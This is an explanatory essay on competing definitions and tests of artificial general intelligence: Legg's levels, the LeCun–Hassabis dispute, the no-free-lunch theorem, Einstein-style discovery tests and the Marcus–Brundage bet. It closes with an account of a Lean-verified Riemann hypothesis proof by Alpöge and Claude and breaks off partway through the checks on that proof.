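| Reason like an average person, with gaps elsewhere | Weak AGI | No name |
| Do what average people can do | Strong AGI (computer tasks) | Minimal AGI (cognitive tasks) |
| Do what the most able people can do | Weak superintelligence | Full AGI |
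| Go far beyond any human | Strong superintelligence | Superintelligence |

Two people could therefore agree completely about a machine that matches Einstein and Mozart, yet one would call it AGI and the other superintelligence. Legg says that when he questions people whose forecasts differ from his, he often finds that they expect the same events but use the term "AGI" differently.

Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. First, testers measure typical human performance on a set of perhaps thousands of tasks, and the system has to reach that level on all of them. If it does, a team spends a month or more looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may look inside the system and try whatever it likes. If the team finds nothing after a few months, Legg would accept that the system is an AGI for most practical purposes.

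The second stage is a good way to stop developers from preparing for known questions, because nobody can prepare for a search like this. It also excludes systems that can do only one thing. Hannah Fry, who interviewed Legg, asked him about a rival test in which a machine has to turn a sum of money into a million dollars. Legg replied that many people would struggle to do that, while a trading program might manage it and be able to do nothing else.

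Minimal AGI is a demanding standard, however. Suppose that the first stage has 1,000 tasks and "typical" means the median. Half of all people are below the median on any given task, so the average person would fail about 500 of them. Even if the pass mark were so low that 95% of people reached it on each task, the average person would fail 50. Because Legg's lowest level requires passing every task, it would exclude most people, and probably everyone. The earlier Levels of AGI grid, which Legg co-wrote, is more lenient because a system needs to reach the required level on only most tasks.

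A machine that passed would also be far above average at many things. Legg noted that AI systems already spoke about 150 languages but were still poor at learning a job over time and at counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. By the time developers have fixed the last such weakness, the strengths will have grown too. A commenter under the LessWrong post recalled a chart in which the first system to reach human level on every axis is well above that level on most of them.

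In the interview, Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, a forecast he has held since 2009. He guessed it would arrive in about two years, though he said it could take one or five. He expected full AGI three to six years after that, and agreed that it would come within a decade.

### The case that people are specialists

Legg and the LessWrong author both assume that people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, denies it. On a podcast in late 2025, he called the concept "complete BS" and human generality an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun and three co-authors made the full argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026), which contends that people are specialists who can't see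 their own limits.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is excellent compared with other people, but it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that beats him easily. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is merely much less bad. LeCun explained on the podcast that looking ahead through the possible moves takes speed and memory that brains don't have.

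They explain this by saying that evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world. Walking across a cluttered room therefore feels easy to people, though it is hard for robots, and chess feels hard, though it is easy for computers. This mismatch is known as Moravec's paradox. People notice the tasks they can do and seldom think about the rest, such as finding their way by echolocation, so they believe their abilities cover nearly everything.

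The chess example is weaker than it looks, because it concerns how well a person performs a skill, not how many skills a person can learn. Carlsen loses to a computer, but he learned chess, as almost anyone can, and he could have learned bookkeeping instead. A person who learned a thousand skills would have a very broad range even if a machine were better at every one of them.

The argument from evolution is more serious, because it concerns what people can learn at all. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Yet the companion to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies notes that humans now fly faster than a peregrine falcon dives and go deeper than a sperm whale, although their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Either the evolved range is very wide and includes building aircraft and submarines,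 or people can adapt to tasks they did not evolve for.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and others proved several versions of it in the 1990s. One is about learners that sort things into two classes after seeing some labeled examples. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every such learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on unseen cases across all possible problems of this kind.

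Suppose a bakery is either open or closed on each of four days, and a learner sees the first three days and predicts the fourth. A sensible learner predicts whatever happened on most of the first three days, and a perverse one predicts the opposite. There are 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Each sequence of three days fits two of them, one with the bakery open on the fourth day and one with it closed. Each learner is therefore right in 8 of the 16 patterns, as is any other learner with a fixed rule.

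Real bakeries tend to keep regular hours. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the bakery does the same thing on all four days, split evenly between always open and always closed, and that the other 14 patterns share the remaining 40% equally. The sensible learner gets both steady patterns right and 6 of the other 14, which comes to 60% + 40% × 6/14, or about 77%.

| Learner | All 16 patterns equally likely | Steady patterns 60% likely |
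|---|---|---|
| Predicts what happened on most of the earlier days | 50% | 77% |
| Predicts the opposite | 50% | 23% |

The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and nearly all possible problems have no pattern to learn, so it doesn't show that all learners are equally good at the problems people actually have. A related version covers search, such as looking for the highest point on a map. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for all search methods to perform equally on average over a set of equally likely problems: shuffling the heights among the places on any map in the set must always produce another map in the set. Shuffling would destroy the slopes of real landscapes. The paper reports that the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

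Goldblum and colleagues looked for evidence that one learner can exploit regularities in many fields. They gave networks designed to recognize images tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged as pictures. The networks still fitted the correct labels better than random labels. Language models assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and even untrained models with random settings did so. Real data from very different fields are also simpler than random data, so a flexible learner with a bias toward simplicity can do well in many of them.

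Wolpert doesn't recommend treating all problems as equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he calls this assumption a tool for proving other results and writes that the theorems "in no sense" advocate it. He was less cautious in the 1990s, when he described it as "the average case (!)", according to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022). That paper replies that starting from equal likelihoods needs as much justification as starting from any other assumption.

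*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the equal-likelihood assumption absurd for any real situation, but concedes that it is circular to expect patterns to continue because they have continued so far. David Hume raised this philosophical problem in the 18th century. It doesn't help the case against human generality, because specialists couldn't learn anything either in a world without lasting patterns.

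Chollet once drew the same conclusion as LeCun. Mind Matters (2018) quotes an essay in which he wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and that the theorem proves it. By 2019 he held the milder view that human intelligence is general in a limited sense.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero, so a specialist will do better on any task it concentrates on. This would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately, but a person who has learned arithmetic for physics doesn't have to relearn it for bookkeeping.

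The trade-off can still be real over a finite range of tasks. Training a model on one task sometimes makes it worse at another, and AlphaFold achieved its breakthrough by concentrating on protein structure. The psychologist Alison Gopnik made a similar point about people to Scientific American, saying that young children learn quickly and flexibly but that the same changeable minds make them poor long-term planners. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that an AI that can both fold laundry and predict how proteins fold won't match a specialist at the protein task, unless it contains specialized parts. That exception is a large concession, because a system with a specialized part for every job could still do every job.

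### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general". The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepted the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He regards both brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. In his view, such a system could in principle learn anything that a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

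Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people don't have enough time or memory. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, a real person can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. They are right that the idealization leaves out a lot. A person with pencil and paper could carry out a chess program's steps by hand and eventually find the same moves. But if the program performs a billion operations per move, each move would take the person about 32 years at one operation a second.

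Being a Turing machine in principle is also too easy a test. An old home computer would pass it if someone kept adding memory, and nobody thinks such a computer is generally intelligent. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran argued in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a universal machine can imitate any other, but usually much more slowly. If intelligence includes acting in good time, the imitator may therefore be much less intelligent than the machine it imitates.

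Hassabis's other reply is stronger. He finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. This is evidence about what people have actually learned to do, and it doesn't depend on assuming unlimited memory.

The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains most convincingly how LeCun and Hassabis can both be partly right. People can't learn to do everything that is physically possible, so their intelligence isn't universal, and they can't match the best chess programs within the time limits of a game. But generality comes in degrees, and a person is immensely more general than Deep Blue, which couldn't even play checkers. The companion concedes that nobody has a mature formal theory of these degrees. Even so, refusing to call people general because they fall short of a maximum that nothing reaches would be as odd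 as saying that no one is tall because someone could always be taller.

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed less about the state of the technology than this quarrel suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun said large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

### Learning tasks and doing them

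Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by two questions. The first is whether the AI must be able to do the tasks as soon as it is finished or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's definition, for example, requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, so the AI must already be able to do the tasks, and only important tasks count.

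They prefer learning to doing because learning is easier to measure. Checking that an AI can *do* everything requires an ever-growing list of tests, whereas learning can be measured by the time a system takes to pick up a new skill. LeCun made the same choice in a later post, where he paraphrased the psychologist Jean Piaget as saying that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know" (quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*).

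They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. It would not have to master all of these at once. They would measure progress by how quickly it learns new tasks.

The focus on learning is an improvement, but speed of learning doesn't measure breadth, either here or in Chollet's definition. Evaluators would still have to choose the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which ones are useful.

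SAI is also a strange goal for people who reject generality. A system that could learn to beat humans at any human task would be more general than any person, and probably more capable than Legg's full AGI, which only has to match the best people. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out neither this system nor an AGI defined by human tasks, because human tasks are a small and highly patterned part of all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues reject definitions of AGI based on human tasks mainly because they think "general" is the wrong word for them. They argue that a field's name for its goal affects what researchers try to build, and that copying humans is too limited an aim.

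### One person and all of humanity

Both sides often switch between examples of what one person can do and what the whole species can do. No individual could build a 747. It took thousands of people with different training, who relied on the work of earlier generations. "Humans can do it" may mean that a typical person can, that at least one person can, or that a large organization can with enough time, and these are very different requirements for a machine.

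A person could also learn far more than they ever do. A school-leaver might become a nurse, a welder or an accountant, but if each trade takes five years to master, a working life of 40 years has room for at most eight. Humanity covers thousands of trades because different people learn different ones. Legg's full AGI has to do in one system what the best of these people can do, so it resembles a population of experts more than an individual like Einstein, who was a great physicist but not a great composer.

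Even humanity as a whole isn't universal. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that people with computers and people in organizations come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, but that institutions have blind spots of their own. Its author thinks the no-free-lunch theorems are uninteresting here, since nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in every environment. He worries more that performing well even in most environments may be very hard.

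Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, researchers at the University of California, San Diego and the University of Virginia, hold that the fair comparison for a machine is an individual person. In a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, which Daily Nous summarizes, they argue that people credit one another with general intelligence on the basis of conversation and problem-solving, and that machines deserve the same treatment. They conclude that, by this standard, machines already have general intelligence. They mention the view that even humans lack general intelligence, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

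Their choice of the individual is sensible, but the same performance may be weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine, as Chollet argued about chess programs. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent.

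## Why have great discoveries been proposed as the test?

Maudlin's table of stored answers could not contain an answer that nobody knows. A new discovery is therefore a tempting test of intelligence, and some people would call a machine an AGI if it made a single great one.

### What a discovery would prove

A machine can't have memorized the answer to an unsolved problem, although the ingredients of a solution may already be in the literature. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?") that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions and didn't just search by brute force. The fact that it combined ideas mathematicians had already published is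 a weak objection, since most human discoveries do the same.

Success is also hard to fake. A fluent chatbot can impress the person talking to it without being right, but a proof checker will reject a wrong proof however fluent it is. The machine's share of the credit is easier to exaggerate. If a person chose the approach or noticed the crucial error, the discovery is partly theirs, so a fair test needs a record of who did what.

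A third argument is that discovery seems to use many abilities together. A researcher has to pick a question, plan an approach, judge which partial results are worth pursuing and learn from failures, sometimes for years. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, write that a paradigm-shifting discovery in physics would require an AI to identify the right questions, hold on to risky hypotheses long enough to test them, and build new theories from abstract principles. It is only an expectation, though a natural one, that a machine with all these abilities could also do routine tasks such as keeping a calendar. Many people once assumed that chess required general intelligence, and *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) objects that tests based on a single task make the same assumption about that task without showing it to be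 true.

Finally, discoveries appeal as a test because they change the world. In a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis calls AI "potentially the ultimate tool to advance the frontier of knowledge" and hopes that it will help with questions such as what time and gravity are. A machine that answered them would matter enormously, whether or not people called it generally intelligent. This is a good reason to want discoveries, but it isn't evidence that making them requires general intelligence. AlphaFold, for example, was a breakthrough in biology even though it is a narrow system.

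### Learning without a teacher

According to the LessWrong commenter, Steven Byrnes describes AGI as not knowing how to do something and then working it out. Byrnes (2024) gives examples in *Artificial General Intelligence*. A future AGI could take seed capital and found a company as skillfully as the best human CEO who works remotely. It could also invent new science and technology from scratch, and operate a robot by remote control with great skill after very little practice.

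On Byrnes's account, operating a robot after a little practice and inventing new science use the same ability, even though the first seems to fit the breadth standard and the second the hard-problem standard. An apprentice works out how to do something that the teacher can already do. Scientific discovery is the same kind of learning, but without a teacher, a textbook or an answer key.

This definition connects the two standards better than the others do, and it explains why someone who cares about learnable skills might still be impressed by a theorem. It also fits Chollet's point about Deep Blue, since the engineers had done most of the problem-solving.

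However, skill at one kind of learning doesn't guarantee skill at another. Someone practicing with a robot arm immediately sees the result of each movement, whereas Einstein spent years on general relativity with very little experimental evidence. Mathematics is unusual because a proof checker can give immediate feedback even on a problem that nobody has solved. A machine might use that feedback to make discoveries and still be poor at learning an office job, where the only feedback may be a client's slight annoyance.

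### Hassabis's Einstein test

The best-known discovery test uses a problem that someone has already solved. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Another version sets the cutoff at 1901 and tests for special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

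A past discovery has practical advantages over an open problem as a test. The examiners know the right answer and know that a person could find it at the time. By contrast, a machine that fails to prove an open conjecture may have failed because the conjecture is false. Examiners can also repeat the test with other discoveries, such as evolution or quantum mechanics.

Hassabis's definition of AGI is separate from this test. In an interview in Davos, he defined AGI as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive abilities humans have, adding "And I mean all", as heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports. He also said that solving an equation or a conjecture isn't enough. The system would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures itself, like a new Einstein, or make art like a Picasso or a Mozart. He said this months before the Riemann proof, so he wasn't raising the bar in response to it.

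Hassabis's test fits his definition only if a machine that derives relativity must also have every other human ability, which the test doesn't check. In the same interview, he complained that current AI has a "goldfish brain", because once a session ends, it forgets what it looked up. A machine with that defect might still derive relativity within one very long session. The test makes more sense as a check on one ability, perhaps the one Hassabis expects to be hardest to build.

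Others would give the machine a different label. A year before Hassabis's speech, *The Einstein Test* (2025) proposed having machines reproduce celebrated discoveries. It treats success as a strong sign of superintelligence, because the machine would match some of the greatest minds in history. In Legg's terms, such a machine would have met one of the requirements for full AGI.

### Why posing a problem might be harder than solving one

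In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a theoretical reason for ranking the invention of a theory above the proof of a theorem. Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter, in which a scientist begins with experience, makes an intuitive jump to a set of axioms, deduces their consequences and checks these against experience.

Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning:

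- **Deduction** applies a known rule to a case and predicts the result. Proving a theorem from accepted premises is an example.
- **Induction** infers a rule from many cases and their results, as a language model does when it learns from text.
- **Abduction** proposes a new explanation for what someone has observed. This is Einstein's jump.

Zahavy argues that Einstein couldn't have reached general relativity by induction, because there was too little data, or by deduction, because deduction starts from axioms. He accepts that a modern language model could plausibly deduce the rest of the theory from Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks it is "structurally incapable" of making the jump to those assumptions.

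Shalyt and colleagues reach a similar but milder conclusion by sorting discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. They find AI examples of the first two, but as of July 2026 they enter a question mark for the third.

The distinction between proving and inventing is useful, but the two overlap. A hard proof can require concepts nobody has thought of, and Mullainathan saw small examples of this in the Erdős result. Zahavy's claim about what language models can never do is also much stronger than his evidence, a historical case study of one physicist. An experiment would be more convincing, and several people have tried one.

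### Attempts to run the test

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked the model to explain them. Zhang, drawing on Philip Ball's 2026 article in *Nature*, reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. That is close to the idea of light quanta, which Einstein used to explain the effect in 1905.

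The model did not develop the idea further. Most of its attempts failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books that did not seem to reflect an understanding of how the phenomena were related. Even the good answer is weak evidence, because picking it out from the bad ones required a reader who knew about light quanta.

Hla also gave the model a large hint for general relativity, the elevator thought experiment. A person in a closed elevator can't tell whether they feel gravity or the elevator accelerating upwards. Einstein had that idea himself in 1907, and it was a large part of the step to general relativity. A later cutoff date can help the model just as much. Text from before 1900 contains no special relativity, while a complete library from 1911 would include it, along with Einstein's early papers on gravity. Hassabis's version, which uses the 1911 cutoff, therefore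 starts after Einstein had made considerable progress towards general relativity.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the largest of these "vintage" models when it came out. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931 so that it could not have memorized modern test questions. In one experiment, they showed vintage models a few programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. The models succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Given a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, talkie wrote the function that moves it back by changing a plus to a minus. The result is modest, but it is clean evidence of learning a new skill, which is hard to get from ordinary chatbots.

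Keeping later information out of the training data proved difficult. An early version of talkie correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and named laws he had signed, and the larger version had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. Such information can get in because some documents have the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. A leak like this would invalidate an Einstein test, since one footnote about curved space could reveal the answer.

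There is also too little good text. Books from 1930 exist only on paper, and scanning software makes many mistakes. For the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary scans reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human-transcribed text. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less, and talkie's text is mainly in English, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he read published in German.

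The models that are fit for the test are therefore years behind the best ones, which were all trained on text about relativity. In Hla's test, a small model trained on old text didn't rediscover modern physics. We can infer very little from this about what the systems of late 2026 could do if their training data contained nothing about Einstein or his work.

Another approach is to use a modern model and disguise the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a language model is given two rival explanations and must pick the one that reinterprets the existing theory. In one pair, Lorentz and Einstein use the same formulas, but Lorentz keeps the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. The model, a fairly small one from OpenAI, was given three versions of each case. The first kept the real names, the second replaced every name, and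 the third replaced the names and also removed the figures on how well each explanation fitted the data. Guessing would get 50% right.

| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no fit figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or gray dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
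| All | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Overall, the model did well only when it could see the real names. The paper concludes that it was recognizing episodes from history, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the model also got 83% on the two invented cases, which it could not have read about. The names probably also helped it understand what the symbols meant. Relativity was the only case the model always got right when the names were disguised, because its characteristic formula, 1/√(1 − v²), is recognizable whatever the symbols are called. Relativity may therefore be one of the worst subjects for a discovery test, although it is the most popular.

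Simulated worlds avoid the problem of old text. Mullainathan and his colleagues gave an AI model built for orbital mechanics many simulated solar systems that followed Newton's laws, then looked for the law of gravity in what it had learned. They found a different law for each solar system, all of them wrong. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, lead author Keyon Vafa says the question was only whether AI had so far made the leap from good predictions to a model of the world, not whether it ever could. The result is a warning that accurate predictions don't prove understanding, but we can't learn much about a general chatbot from a model built for orbits.

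### How much one result can prove

Even a clean test would have given only one result. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 500 chance of solving any given open problem, and its developers try it on 500 of them. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (499/500)^500, or about 63%. The developers would announce the one solution, and the public would never hear of the other 499 attempts. A success is much more impressive if someone named the problem in advance, as people have done with the Riemann hypothesis for decades.

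A failure is even less informative. Nearly everyone alive in 1911, including nearly every physicist, would have failed Hassabis's test. If a person of ordinary intelligence is almost certain to fail, the test can't distinguish a machine with ordinary intelligence from a machine with none. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* adds that a pass-or-fail result is a poor guide for developers because it doesn't show how close a failed machine came to passing.

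The result also depends heavily on which problem the examiner chooses. By the middle of 2026, AI would have passed a test that asked for the solution to a decades-old conjecture, because of the Erdős result, but failed one that asked for a new mathematical framework for physics. An examiner could reasonably call either one a great discovery. A test with many problems from different fields would be fairer, but if the fields are very different, it also starts to measure breadth.

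### Ten tasks, ordinary and exceptional

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet that combined both kinds of evidence. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on, none of which requires a body.

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
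- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The most able people:** write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of success to break even. Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

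The rules also limit how much developers can specialize, which makes the list partly a test of learnable skills. Developers may adapt a system to a task, since people also need to see films before they can write one, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task.

The threshold of eight tasks excludes both imaginary systems that illustrated the two standards. The system that can learn a hundred ordinary jobs but discovers nothing could do the six ordinary and expert tasks but would need two more to pass. The system that settles a famous conjecture but can't learn an office job might manage the scientific discovery and the proofs but would fail almost everything else. However, a system could pass without making any discovery, by doing every task except the discovery and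 the screenplay.

Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. A reader commented that the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. The list also shows how quickly ideas about what is difficult can change. In 2024 it grouped making proofs checkable by computer with Nobel-caliber discoveries, but less than two years later the Riemann proof came already written in Lean.

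A panel of judges will settle the bet and may take months to decide. That should be long enough to check a legal brief for invented cases, but may not be long enough to recognize a paradigm shift. The Nobel committee didn't give Einstein a prize until 1922, and it singled out his 1905 work on the photoelectric effect, not relativity.

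## Does solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis take general intelligence?

Researchers call a task AI-complete if they believe only a system with general intelligence could do it. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", which computer scientists use for a family of problems where a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for solving all of them. At various times, people have thought that machine translation, computer vision and dealing with unexpected events were AI-complete.

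If a problem really is AI-complete, one can draw a conclusion about whatever solves it:

1. Only a general intelligence could solve this problem.
2. This system solved it.
3. Therefore, this system is a general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is very hard to establish because it covers every method anyone might find. A similar premise about translation would have been false, because engineers eventually built dedicated programs that translate well enough for everyday use and can't do anything else.

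The analogy with NP-complete problems also fails for a single theorem. Yampolskiy's formal definition of an AI-complete problem requires a quick procedure for converting every other AI problem into it, and nobody knows how to convert a task like planning a wedding into a question about prime numbers. Once the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, a program can "solve" it again by printing the proof. The hypothesis could therefore be AI-complete only in the looser sense that finding the first proof takes general intelligence.

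### The chess precedent

Chess once seemed to require general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry.

The guess was reasonable, since strong human chess players seem to use many different abilities. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* quotes a list of them from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, including learning abstract concepts, making flexible plans and perhaps modeling the opponent's thinking. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 without most of these abilities.

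The article explains the basic method with a much simpler program that its author and two classmates wrote in 2001, which beat their professor. The program listed every possible sequence of four moves and scored the resulting positions by counting pieces, with nine points for a queen and five for a rook. It then worked backwards to find the best first move, assuming each side would always choose its best move. Deep Blue scored positions in a more sophisticated way and examined about 200 million of them per second, but it also searched through moves, an ability that was no help with poetry.

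Bostrom concluded that a special-purpose algorithm had been enough for excellent chess, and he speculated that other abilities might also need only a surprisingly simple algorithm. This matters for the argument about AI-complete problems because a problem may not require the abilities people use to solve it.

Understanding AI objects to drawing general conclusions from chess. The game has simple, fixed rules and no hidden information, so a faster computer can always look further ahead. Running an organization or inventing a technology requires knowledge that looking ahead cannot supply. The objection is good for most of life but weaker for mathematics, where the rules of proof are also fixed and nothing is hidden. Someone who generalized from chess might well have expected a narrow program to prove the Riemann hypothesis too.

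In February 2025 a mathematician replied to an online essay about what AI still lacked. The mathematician was annoyed by the common assumption that the Riemann hypothesis could be proved without judgment, memory, creativity or the ability to manage complexity, and argued that a person who proved it would show all of these along the way. Research is unlike an exam, because whoever writes an exam question already has a solution in mind. Chess takes more calculation than many areas of mathematics but has no deep structure to discover.

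The essayist largely agreed, and expected that AI would replace some judgment with brute search, especially in mathematics, but would still need much better judgment to solve hard open problems. At the time there was no solution to examine.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

The original form of the hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose inputs are points on a plane. Apart from some zeros that mathematicians already understood, all its zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. Riemann proposed that these zeros all lie on the strip's center line, at 1/2. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made proof of a weaker result, that none of these zeros is more than 3/8 from that line. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that even this result had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would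 have.

The timeline Claude compiled of Alpöge's work begins on the same day. Its first entry is a version of an argument by the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes that entry to OpenAI's release.

Around 1969 Stepanov found a simple way to prove cases of a related hypothesis, in which curves take the place of the whole numbers. His method limits the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, so there can be at most 12 points. If the polynomial has a triple zero at every point, as (x − 2)³ has at 2, each point accounts for three of the 12 zeros, so there can be at most four points. The number of times a zero counts is called its multiplicity, and for a given degree, a higher multiplicity at every point gives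 a tighter limit.

The hard part was finding something like multiplicity for whole numbers. Mathematicians normally detect a multiple zero by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number such as 7. Alpöge had a toy version of the problem in which two different ideas worked together, and he guided Claude to a part of the real problem that resembled it. There they replaced multiplicity with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. Each lift in a chain imitates one step of multiplicity.

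Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X lifts for a sum over prime powers up to X, so a sum up to one million would need about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge thought this one suggestion would astonish other mathematicians, and said there were dozens of similar moments. He has said that he knows little about some of the functions involved, so Claude supplied expertise he lacked. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote in the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes.

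By October 20 they had chosen which sum over prime powers to use, and on November 16 they had a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. That was 41 days after the first entry, although Alpöge and Claude had already been doing mathematics together for months.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the finished argument into three stages:

1. Number theory, including the chains of theta lifts, gives an upper limit for a weighted sum over primes. The limit holds throughout certain long stretches of numbers from Y to Y^(3/2), for example from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are such stretches as far out as one likes.
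2. A zero to the right of the middle line would contradict this limit, so there are none.
3. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line. A zero on the left would need a partner on the right, so every zero must be on the line itself.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

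### How mathematicians checked it

Alpöge published the proof on November 20 only as Lean code, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. Claude had already done something similar in September, when it took 11 days to turn a 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*.

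Checking the proof didn't require anyone to read all 17 million lines, which no person could have done in a weekend. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answers them in turn.

- **Does the formal statement mean what it should?** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted the wording.
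- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **Does it prove that exact statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
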